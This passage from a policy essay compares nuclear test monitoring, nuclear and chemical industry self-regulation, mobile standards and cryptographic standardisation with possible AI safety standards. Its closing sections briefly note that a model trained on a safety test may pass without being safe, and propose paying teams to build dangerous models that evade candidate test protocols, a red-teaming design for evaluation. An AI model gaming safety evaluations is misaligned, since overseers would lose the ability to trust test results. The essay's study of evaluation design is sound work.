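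The monitoring network operates anyway, on a provisional basis, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. About 90% of the planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories, spread across 89 countries, are complete, according to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. The United States kept building the system after its Senate rejected the treaty, and the last American infrasound station, in Antarctica, was certified on 5 October 2026, 27 years after that vote.

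That rejection counts against the hope that good technical work will produce political agreement. Woo and Hoell point out in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force* that concerns about verification were a key reason for the 1999 vote. More than two decades of shared design and testing had not convinced enough senators that the treaty could be verified.

The network also cannot reliably detect tests with very low yields. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, but the network's data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing in response to alleged Chinese and Russian tests.

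Money is another weak point. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that the EU is worried about a frozen budget and has urged countries to pay their arrears. Governments can also cut off data. In 2020 new Russian rules ended a separate arrangement, in place since 1992, under which a station in northern Russia sent waveforms to NORSAR.

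### Why countries shared data, and what they did not give up

Sharing seismic data is close to a coordination problem, because a country that invents its own format mainly makes its own data less useful. The data also have civilian value, and earthquake agencies used the bulletins from the third test to improve their own bulletins. Participation was voluntary, and no penalties were needed to sustain it.

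The protocol did not solve the cooperation problem of stopping nuclear tests. France carried out its last test in January 1996 and China in July 1996, both while the third rehearsal was running. Neither country broke the exchange's rules, since the protocol covered only how to record and share signals.

The restraint since then is more encouraging. No state is openly violating the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association, although it is not legally in force. A high chance of detection may be part of the reason, as the model of repeated rounds would predict. But the United States also had less to learn from another test, having already conducted more than 1,000. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have all tested since 1996, had far less experience and never signed.

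Although no treaty backed the group, governments created it, appointed its experts and paid for the stations. Dahlman considers this formal link to governments important because it made states more willing to invest. The group also had a long mandate and only two chairmen in 20 years. It is therefore poor evidence that companies or scientists could build something similar without government support.

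### The limits of the comparison with AI

The biggest difference is that outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion without permission from the country testing the bomb. On 28 December 1988, two Norwegian arrays (groups of linked seismometers) automatically detected a Soviet test of just 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, roughly 4,000 kilometres away. An AI model that can help design a biological weapon sends out no such signal, so evaluators usually depend on the developer for access. A shared AI protocol would therefore do little to help catch a developer that refuses to be tested.

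AI also changes faster. The physics of seismic waves stayed the same during the 17 years the group took to get from its first design to a full rehearsal, but a test for AI models can become too easy within a year or two. Experts would have to keep revising it, and each revision could reopen old arguments.

The scientists practiced on earthquakes, and that approach may carry over better to AI. Government institutes that jointly test AI models could practice on older or openly published ones and compare methods without exposing anyone's latest system. They would still need permission to test the models that matter most.

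## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: safety rules set by industry

The seismologists in Geneva worked for governments, but companies have also set up safety bodies, usually after an accident at one company turned the public against the whole industry. American nuclear utilities founded such a body in 1979, and American chemical makers started a safety programme in 1989. The nuclear body seems to have worked well, but the chemical programme did not, at least in its first years.

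### One company's accident, everyone's problem

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. Before then, many utility executives had seen a nuclear plant as just another power station and left the difficult daily running to others, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

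Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, points out that no law or presidential order required this. But a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, already made the owners of nuclear plants share the cost of a large accident at any plant, and Devanney thinks Three Mile Island made them notice that shared liability. The title of the standard history, *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), describes the utilities' position. They united against the threat from unsafe plants within their own industry.

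Chemical makers had a similar experience. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a company with a clean record could do little by itself to win back trust.

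### How INPO inspects a plant

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, described INPO's methods in detail because it wanted a similar body for offshore drilling. An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other plants for that one inspection. Nobody from the utility under inspection could take part.

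INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. The inspection team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site, a week writing its report and perhaps another week going through it with INPO's president. At the site, the team looked at operations, maintenance and engineering, and watched control-room crews handle simulated emergencies.

Each site then got a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites got a 1, 40% to 50% got a 2, and most of the rest got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

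INPO has since lightened the routine for good plants. Its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes the current system, in which a full review alternates with a smaller visit at the two-year mark. The basic team for the smaller visit has only four people, but INPO adds more if the plant is doing badly. Its staff also follow every plant's data between visits. This saves a lot of work, but INPO has to rely on the data to detect a decline that a larger team might have seen on site.

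### What gives the grades force

INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its licence. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives privately and shows them every site's grade, from 1 (best) upwards. An executive whose site has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO names and congratulates only the sites with a 1. The executives also have a practical reason to care about each other's grades, and some offer to lend staff to a struggling plant.

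The industry's mutual insurance company also sees the grades, and charges plants with better grades lower premiums. No utility has ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover.

The public does not see the grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, meets INPO four times a year, and INPO notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. If INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it lets the utility report the breach first, but accepts that it must make sure the NRC finds out.

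INPO made its reputation at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the response, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The company submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure clearly mattered, but it had not fixed the plant before the NRC used its legal power.

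American nuclear plants became safer. By 2011 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns a year than in the 1980s, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates". It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member, so there are no non-members to compare. The utilities also had another reason to improve, because in the early 1980s, according to the National Academies, the NRC was considering stricter rules on how they managed their plants. The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear with financial regulation, still give INPO's monitoring and incentives part of the credit for the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk.

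The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. Another risk is that the regulator will leave too much to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had done this. If INPO's success depends on the NRC, the NRC could undermine the arrangement by stepping back because INPO is doing well.

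### Nuclear operators across the Cold War divide

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 showed that a reactor accident could damage the industry in other countries. In 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which has a head office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Its peer reviews are much like those of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which runs the Atlanta centre. But no world regulator can close a plant that ignores a WANO review, so WANO depends more than INPO does on its members' goodwill.

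WANO had carried out roughly 400 reviews before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. A month later its chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011). WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to reactor operation but not to reactor design. Safety reviews also often assumed that only one reactor at a site would fail, but three melted down at Fukushima.

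That October, WANO acknowledged gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design, but denied that the accident was its failure, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. Its members voted unanimously for reforms. Dalrymple, who interviewed WANO's new leaders, reports that WANO shortened the time between reviews from six years to four and planned to expand its staff from 170 to nearly 400. It now also collects about 60 indicators every quarter from each of its more than 400 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

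WANO would not publish its reviews. Its president, Vladimir Asmolov, proposed publishing them in 2012, but the incoming chairman, Jacques Regaldo, argued that people say different things when they know their words will become public. Regaldo has a point, since inspectors need plant staff to talk frankly. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling a strict review from a lenient one. WANO's chief executive told EPRI Journal (2017) that some in the industry had found its programmes inconsistent between regions, and that its London office had started to oversee them more closely.

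WANO has survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though with some strain. It moved Ukraine's main nuclear operator from the Moscow centre to the Paris one in March 2022, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022), but the parties had agreed on a move before the invasion. The closed Chornobyl plant also left the Moscow centre, partly because the centre had not condemned Russia's actions, but the plant stayed in WANO, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear operators' group WANO says plant safety 'has no borders'* reports that WANO's members later promised support both to Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian plant under Russian occupation, and to the Kursk plant in Russia.

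American and Chinese companies also cooperate through WANO. Two Chinese state-owned operators belong to its Atlanta centre, which INPO runs, and the centre helped them bring new reactors into service. Frontier AI has no comparable agreement between firms of rival states. But politics still limits cooperation through WANO. INPO writes in the NRC report that increasingly complex American export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO in recent years.

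### Responsible Care and its missing inspectors

Canadian chemical makers launched Responsible Care in 1985. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

The codes specified which activities companies had to carry out, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, and no outsider had to check the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron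 fist". The association could expel members, but at the time of the study it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

This meant that polluters could join to improve their image, and that members could sign the codes and then do very little. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme, but King and Lenox tested for them with emissions data.

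### What King and Lenox measured

American factories above a certain size must report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports for 1987 to 1996 to study 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first adjusted for toxicity. A facility's emissions score in a given year is

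$$E = \sum_c w_c e_c,$$

where $e_c$ is the number of pounds of chemical $c$ that it released and $w_c$ is a toxicity weight. The weight is 1 divided by the size of spill, in pounds, that a company must report to the authorities. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

Large facilities emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in its line of business that year, and measured how far each facility's emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's relative emissions are the average of these differences across its facilities, weighted by facility size. A firm counts as improving if its relative emissions fall from one year to the next.

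They found that firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than comparable non-members, by 0.045 a year. The difference is small, about 6% of the standard deviation between firms (0.8), but the programme was meant to speed up improvement.

A second comparison covered total toxicity-weighted emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990. The rise for members was about 9 points smaller, so their reductions barely sped up.

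King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the programme made members worse. The gap in relative emissions is no longer statistically significant when they control for fixed differences between firms. That test is not very sensitive, because it depends on the few firms that joined late or left early. Members' shortfall in the second comparison remains significant under the same control, but members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The safest conclusion is that the data show no benefit to members' emissions.

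### Outside checks and later evidence

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". The association was already moving towards outside checks. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the industry's reply to the researchers in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited their research with directly helping to improve the programme. Basta, writing in the trade press, praised the programme's mandatory compliance and audits and contrasted them with voluntary measures in other industries.

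The audits made it harder for members to do nothing, but audits of management systems are weak evidence of results, as with ISO/IEC 42001. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they cannot show whether the audits helped. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) drew on further studies of Responsible Care from 2003 and still treated free riding and the tendency to attract poor performers as central problems for industry programmes.

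*Changing Business as Usual* gives a more favourable account, in which executives of leading companies press laggards at industry meetings to comply, and this pressure matters more than the threat of expulsion. Peer pressure is important at INPO too, but nuclear executives see grades from inspectors who have spent two weeks at the plant, while the chemical executives of the 1990s mostly had each company's description of itself.

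### Do weak programmes spread good practice?

A programme without penalties could still be useful if it taught companies better methods. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, and other industries had copied it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Members exchanged methods at workshops and were asked under its codes to help suppliers and customers improve, so non-members could also have benefited. The American industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied. They suggest the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and the public to companies outside it.

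Companies may have learned from the codes and workshops, but the evidence for this is weak. If they did, members should have improved at least as fast as other companies, and firms that joined late should have improved after joining. The late joiners showed no significant change. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, and both would have affected companies outside the programme.

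The programme is easier to defend as a first step, because the association already had members and agreed practices when it decided to bring in auditors. The codes also covered more than emissions. King and Lenox did not measure workplace accidents or unexpected releases, which the programme may have done more to prevent.

### Why the nuclear body had more success

Fear for a shared reputation better explains why companies set up these bodies than why they comply afterwards. Suppose a precaution costs a company $1 million and saves its industry an expected loss of $50 million, which all the companies would share equally. With 26 companies, the number of American nuclear utilities in 2011, each company's share of the saving is about $1.9 million, so the precaution is worth taking. With 160 companies, as in Responsible Care, the share is about $0.3 million, and each company does better by leaving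 the precaution to others. In practice, the largest companies have more to lose, which fits King and Lenox's finding that large and well-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care.

Nuclear plants were also easier to inspect. They stayed in one place and used a few known designs, and their owners competed less with each other, partly because of government regulation. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire inspectors who know as much as the people they inspect. Offshore drilling is more varied, and its federal regulator warned in 2010 that companies might refuse inspections that could reveal confidential technology to competitors. AI developers could easily raise the same objection.

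As in the model of repeated releases, threats of punishment do little unless violators have a real chance of being caught. Under Responsible Care in the 1990s they had almost no chance of being caught, and antitrust law also made it risky for the association to punish its own members. INPO could rely on an insurer and a regulator to impose penalties that it could not.

Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, has a similar backstop in the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The body that three AI developers are planning would have none if it stays free of government oversight. A regulator must also be willing to act. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns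 had misjudged the danger of falling house prices.

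## Mobile networks and encryption: rival states in one standards body

Unlike the American nuclear operators' safety body, the companies that write the specifications for mobile networks have no insurer or regulator behind them. They include American firms and Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer whose equipment the US government has worked hard to keep out of its allies' networks, yet they write one common standard for most of the world. Cryptographers from rival states also share encryption standards, but there the main obstacle was suspicion of one government's motives.

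### From many standards to one

A phone and a mast can communicate only if both follow the same rules for using the radio channel. In the 1980s North America had one analogue system, AMPS, while European countries had several incompatible ones, so a Swedish phone did not work in Britain.

*Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes how Europe and the United States then took opposite approaches to second-generation networks. The European Community mandated a single digital standard, GSM, while American operators could choose among GSM, CDMA, TDMA and iDEN. The US regulator had required AMPS in the early 1980s, but when it began auctioning new licences in December 1994, it let the buyers choose the standard.

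Three main standards competed in third-generation (3G) mobile networks. WCDMA came from European and Japanese companies, CDMA2000 built on the American CDMA system, and the state-owned Chinese company Datang developed TD-SCDMA with Siemens. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, accepted all three in 2000. China's government held back its 3G licences until January 2009, when TD-SCDMA was ready, and then gave each of its three state-owned operators a different standard.

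The split ended with the fourth generation. Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, announced in 2007 that it would move to LTE, the successor to WCDMA. A year later Qualcomm, the American company that had developed CDMA, abandoned its rival design. Another competitor, WiMAX, had Intel's support but lost most of its operators to LTE. China got a version of LTE that works in the same kind of radio spectrum as TD-SCDMA. The fifth generation had no serious rival when engineers completed its first full specification in June 2018.

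### Why competitors keep working together

A consortium called 3GPP writes the LTE and 5G specifications. Regional standards organisations founded it in December 1998, and China's standards organisation joined the next year. Companies send the engineers and do most of the work. They normally decide by consensus, but if they have to vote, a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

No treaty obliges anyone to follow 3GPP's specifications, and 3GPP cannot punish companies that don't. But phones that depart from the specifications may not connect, so operators won't buy them. This is close to the common-format game. Network effects strengthen the incentive to comply, because as more networks use the standard, phones work in more places and chip makers can sell one design more widely.

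Patents give companies a further reason to stay. Members declare which of their patents a product must use to follow the standard, and promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Qualcomm earned more than $5 billion from licensing in its 2024 financial year. Huawei announced in 2021 that it would charge up to $2.50 for each 5G phone that used its patents, including phones sold in countries that had banned its network equipment. A company earns most when the standard includes its inventions and the whole world uses that standard, and leaving would make both less likely.

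The members still fight over whose technology to adopt. In 2016 they had to choose 5G's error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged signal. Huawei backed polar codes and Qualcomm backed LDPC codes. 3GPP chose LDPC for user data and polar codes for the short control messages that manage the connection. There were good engineering reasons for this, since polar codes do well on short messages, but it was also the kind of trade that can settle a game in which each side prefers its own format.

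Governments do play a part in mobile standards. They allocate the radio spectrum, and Europe's mandate gave GSM its first large market. But 3GPP has managed for more than 20 years without political agreement between the United States and China.

### What the split cost

Having several American standards did less harm than one might expect. Gandal and colleagues point out that American subscribers could easily call people on any of the other standards, because the networks had common protocols for connecting to each other. So callers kept the network effect that matters most to them. Customers did lose the ability to keep a phone when they changed operator, or to use it abroad, and manufacturers lost some economies of scale.

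Those losses are hard to quantify by comparing Europe with the United States. Americans, unlike Europeans, usually paid to receive mobile calls, which probably affected how quickly people bought phones. American operators would also have built parallel networks under a single standard, as European ones did, so not all of that duplication should be counted as a cost of the split.

China offers a cleaner comparison, because its three operators got their licences in the same month from the same government. At the end of 2012, by the companies' own counts:

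| Operator | Third-generation standard | Mobile customers | Share using the third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | TD-SCDMA | 710 million | 12% |
| China Unicom | WCDMA | 239 million | 32% |
| China Telecom | CDMA2000 | 161 million | 43% |

China Mobile had 64% of all customers but only 38% of third-generation ones. Only part of this gap is due to the standard. China Mobile also had more rural customers, and its large second-generation business gave it less reason to move quickly to the third generation. But its customers did have a worse choice of phones. Apple did not sell an iPhone that worked with TD-SCDMA until January 2014, five years after the licences were issued.

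Having rival standards also had benefits. Many engineers in the early 1990s doubted that CDMA would work commercially, and Europe's mandate did not allow operators there to try it. American operators could, and it did well enough that all three third-generation standards, including Europe's WCDMA, used the same basic technique. A single worldwide standard in 1990 might have delayed that by years.

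Sharing a standard can also weaken the incentive to improve it. Suppose a manufacturer can develop an improvement that costs 6 and produces a gain of 10. If it shares the standard with a competitor and they split the gain equally, it gets only 5 and doesn't go ahead. If each has its own standard, it keeps all 10 and goes ahead. Patent royalties reduce this problem in 3GPP, because a competitor that uses the improvement has to pay for it.

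### Politics in the committee room

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use a Chinese security standard, WAPI. Its encryption algorithm was secret and only a small group of Chinese companies had access to it, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of these companies, which might be a competitor. Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China, and the US government treated the matter as a trade dispute. In April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

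China then proposed WAPI as an international standard. It published the algorithm only in January 2006, when the ballot was already under way, and in March the national members of ISO and IEC rejected WAPI and approved a rival from the IEEE, a US-based engineering association. Chinese regulators later made phone makers include WAPI alongside ordinary Wi-Fi security, which shows that a country with a large enough market can keep its own standard in use at home even if nobody else wants it.

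The United States later accidentally disrupted standards work. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, which meant Americans needed a licence to give them most technology covered by US export rules. Under those rules, "technology" can include what an engineer says in a meeting. A temporary licence at first let companies work with Huawei on 5G standards. In August the department dropped that provision because it thought the existing rules were enough, and issued guidance that it later withdrew.

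Some American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. Participants often did not know which companies the others worked for, so they could not easily be sure that nobody in the room represented a company on the bureau's export-control list. Standards bodies also became less keen to meet in the United States.

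It took three attempts to fix this:

- In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies share low-level technology with Huawei and its affiliates in a standards organisation. Most of the 22 commenters said the uncertainty remained, because other listed companies attended the same meetings.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) extended the exemption to every company on the list and added some software and encryption technology. But it lifted only one type of licence requirement, and since 2020 the department had listed more than 400 organisations under others. One commenter still expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.
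- In July 2024 the bureau took this standards work out of the export rules altogether. Companies could also rely on the new rule when testing products against a standard that was already public.

The evidence of harm comes largely from companies and standards organisations that wanted a wider exemption, so they may have exaggerated the harm. 3GPP kept publishing specifications throughout. But the bureau accepted their argument on national interest grounds. It concluded that giving up American influence over standards was a much greater security threat than letting Huawei hear some low-level technical details.

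### An open competition for a cipher

Encryption also requires both ends to match, because a receiver can't read a message without the cipher (the method of scrambling) used to encrypt it. But users have to trust that the cipher's designer can't secretly break it, and that trust is much harder to achieve than compatibility between radios.

The American cipher DES had faced such doubts since the 1970s. IBM designed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. Because the government kept the reasons for parts of the design secret, critics suspected a backdoor, meaning a hidden weakness that its designer could exploit. Around 1990 outsiders discovered a new form of attack, and the unexplained parts turned out to protect against it.

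When NIST, the US standards agency, needed a replacement, it held an open competition, inviting designs from anyone in the world in 1997. It accepted 15 the next year, published them with their designers' explanations, and let anyone try to break them. The competing teams were highly motivated to find flaws in each other's designs. NIST narrowed the field to five in 1999 and chose Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, in 2000. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. ISO and IEC later adopted AES, and the NSA approved it for encrypting top-secret US documents.

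Nobody had to trust NIST, the NSA or the Belgians very much, because the whole design was public and the people checking it had different loyalties. People are still checking it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack on a shortened form of AES. The attack works on seven of the ten rounds of scrambling used in the most common version and still needs an impractical amount of data, according to The Hacker News (2026). The same research significantly weakened HAWK, one of nine designs left in a newer NIST competition for digital signatures. This is a good result for an open competition, because the weakness was found while HAWK was still only a candidate.

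The algorithm in WAPI was also reconsidered. In 2021, after 15 years of public study, ISO and IEC added it to their main standard for block ciphers under the name SM4.

### A public standard that nobody could check

Publishing a design is not always enough. Dual_EC_DRBG, which NSA experts designed, generates the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. It relies on two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical curve on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work out afterwards what the number was. The generator has a secret state $s$. At each step it computes

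$$s_{i+1} = x(s_i P), \qquad \text{output} = x(s_{i+1} Q) \text{ without its first 16 bits},$$

where $x$ means the horizontal coordinate of a point.

Suppose someone knows a number $e$ for which $P = eQ$. After seeing one output, that person can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits and so recover the point $s_{i+1}Q$. Multiplying it by $e$ gives

$$e(s_{i+1}Q) = s_{i+1}(eQ) = s_{i+1}P,$$

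and the horizontal coordinate of this point is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper can then predict every later output, including the keys.

Whoever chose $P$ and $Q$ could easily have started from $e$. The crucial question was whether anyone knew $e$, and nobody else could tell that from the two points, even after reading the whole specification.

ISO adopted the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in November 2005, before NIST did, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. In 2007 mathematicians in private industry showed that it could hide a backdoor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later revealed that the agency had sought money to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and counted ISO's approval as a success. *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters report published by iTnews,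 adds that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include the generator in its software. ISO and other bodies withdrew their support. The NSA declined to discuss the matter with Reuters, so the backdoor remains officially unconfirmed, though few experts doubt it.

ISO's procedures had not stopped any of this. Giving each country one vote helps members block a proposal they dislike, but it doesn't protect them from a flaw they can't detect.

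### How the NSA lost the next vote

In 2014 the United States proposed two more NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, for an ISO/IEC standard on encryption for small devices with little computing power. Four countries responded to the first consultation. Russia and the United States supported the proposal, while Germany and Norway opposed it. Israel and Japan later also opposed it, so the division did not follow the usual alliances.

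The critics mainly asked for a design rationale, in which designers explain what attacks they tried and why they think the cipher is safe. One of the NSA designers, who was also an editor of the proposed standard, told a 2015 meeting that providing this was not the designers' job. The NSA did publish a document in 2017, but its security section mostly cited work by outsiders.

A dispute over one number shows how little the experts could verify. Both ciphers repeat a simple scrambling step many times, and the security margin is the share of these rounds that the best known attack does not reach. The NSA said this was about 30% on average and never below 25%. For the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and 128-bit keys, which has 68 rounds, the document put the basic attack at 37 rounds. It estimated "very conservatively" that a known effect could add 50% to this, and an attacker can usually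 gain another round at each end. That gives

$$37 \times 1.5 + 2 = 57.5 \text{ rounds},$$

and a margin of only about 15%. After experts complained, the designers said that 50% had been an upper bound and that 25% was more accurate. The margin then comes to 29%. The designers may well have been right, but they did not give outsiders enough information to check the new number.

The country votes were close:

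| Ballot reported in | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| October 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| April 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Many countries abstained. The first ballot was one vote short of the required two-thirds, and the NSA won the second by withdrawing the smaller versions of both ciphers. Experts still had substantial objections, so the committee held a third ballot. Even the October result would probably have failed at the next stage, which also allows no more than a quarter of votes against, because 7 of the 22 votes (32%) were against. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained.

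The ciphers may still have been sound. The NSA said it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them, and Schneier doubted that they had backdoors (*Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, 2018). A British delegate who supported the ciphers told Reuters that nobody had broken them, but also that trust in American government participants was now non-existent. The committee said its decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security. Ashur and Luykx took part in the meetings and are very critical of the NSA, so the agency's side is probably less well told. Still, the agency could have answered many of the objections by explaining its work, but chose not to.

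Despite the rejection, a different ISO/IEC subcommittee, on automatic identification, published a standard in November 2018 that uses Speck in radio tags, according to the IEC (2018). The current edition, from ISO (2026), includes versions of Speck with 64-bit blocks, which the NSA had dropped from the rejected proposal under pressure from cryptographers. A sponsor that loses in one committee can sometimes succeed in another where fewer people are looking for the same problems.

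### A 25-year suspicion that turned out to be wrong

The NSA's reputation also affected standards that were probably honest. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that are now very common in web security. Each of the main ones has the form

$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b,$$

where $b$ comes from putting a "seed" number through a hash function, which scrambles it irreversibly. The NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Anyone could check that a curve came from its seed, but not where the seed came from. The NSA could in principle have tried huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it knew. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, thinks that the Dual_EC_DRBG affair gave people good reason to worry about this.

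In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its model Claude, found that the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result with separate code (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

This makes a backdoor much less plausible, because it limits how many curves the NSA could have tried. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly $2^{26}$. If the agency could pick any of those seconds, and then any of the first 16 ($2^4$) suitable curves that followed, it had about $2^{30}$ options, or a billion. The method that critics worried about required $2^{70}$, about a trillion times as many.

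The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no convincing reason for the gaps, though the estimate already allows generously for them. The finding also does not rule out weaknesses that the NSA did not know of.

Most researchers had trusted the curves anyway, so the practical damage was limited. But Robinson (2026) writes in *A Good Day for Cryptography* that such doubt weakens trust in the internet's infrastructure. A short note in 2000 on how the NSA had made the seeds would have prevented most of the doubt.

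### What AI standards would need

Rivals can share a standard without a political agreement if they have a commercial reason to make their systems compatible, legal permission to take part, and a way to check the specification for themselves. AI safety standards do not clearly meet any of these conditions yet.

The commercial reason is the weakest. A phone has to connect to other companies' networks, but an AI model still works if its developer tests it differently from everyone else. Developers would have more reason to adopt a common test if large customers, insurers or several governments accepted the same result, because one test would then replace many. Patent royalties are unlikely to help much, since a safety test does not earn its inventor the kind of income a radio technique does.

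American export rules could be a serious obstacle to work with Chinese developers. The Commerce Department put one of them, Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025. The 2024 exemption covers only low-level technology, and only for standards that are public or intended for publication. But testers have to keep some AI tests secret, because questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves and a model trained on a test may do well on it without being safe. An American company that shared a secret test with a listed Chinese developer could well fall outside the exemption. The department's export-control bureau was aware of a possible problem by 2022, when it asked whether its rules left enough room for standards work on AI.

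Outsiders can examine a published testing protocol much as they examined AES, even without access to a developer's model. A competition like NIST's could therefore be a good way to choose the protocol. An organiser could publish several candidates and pay rival teams, including Chinese ones, to build dangerous models that pass them. The organiser should probably not let a developer edit a test that its own models must pass, since the NSA's designers were in much the same position when they edited the proposal for Simon and Speck.

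## The European Union's AI standards: a law that waited for its standards

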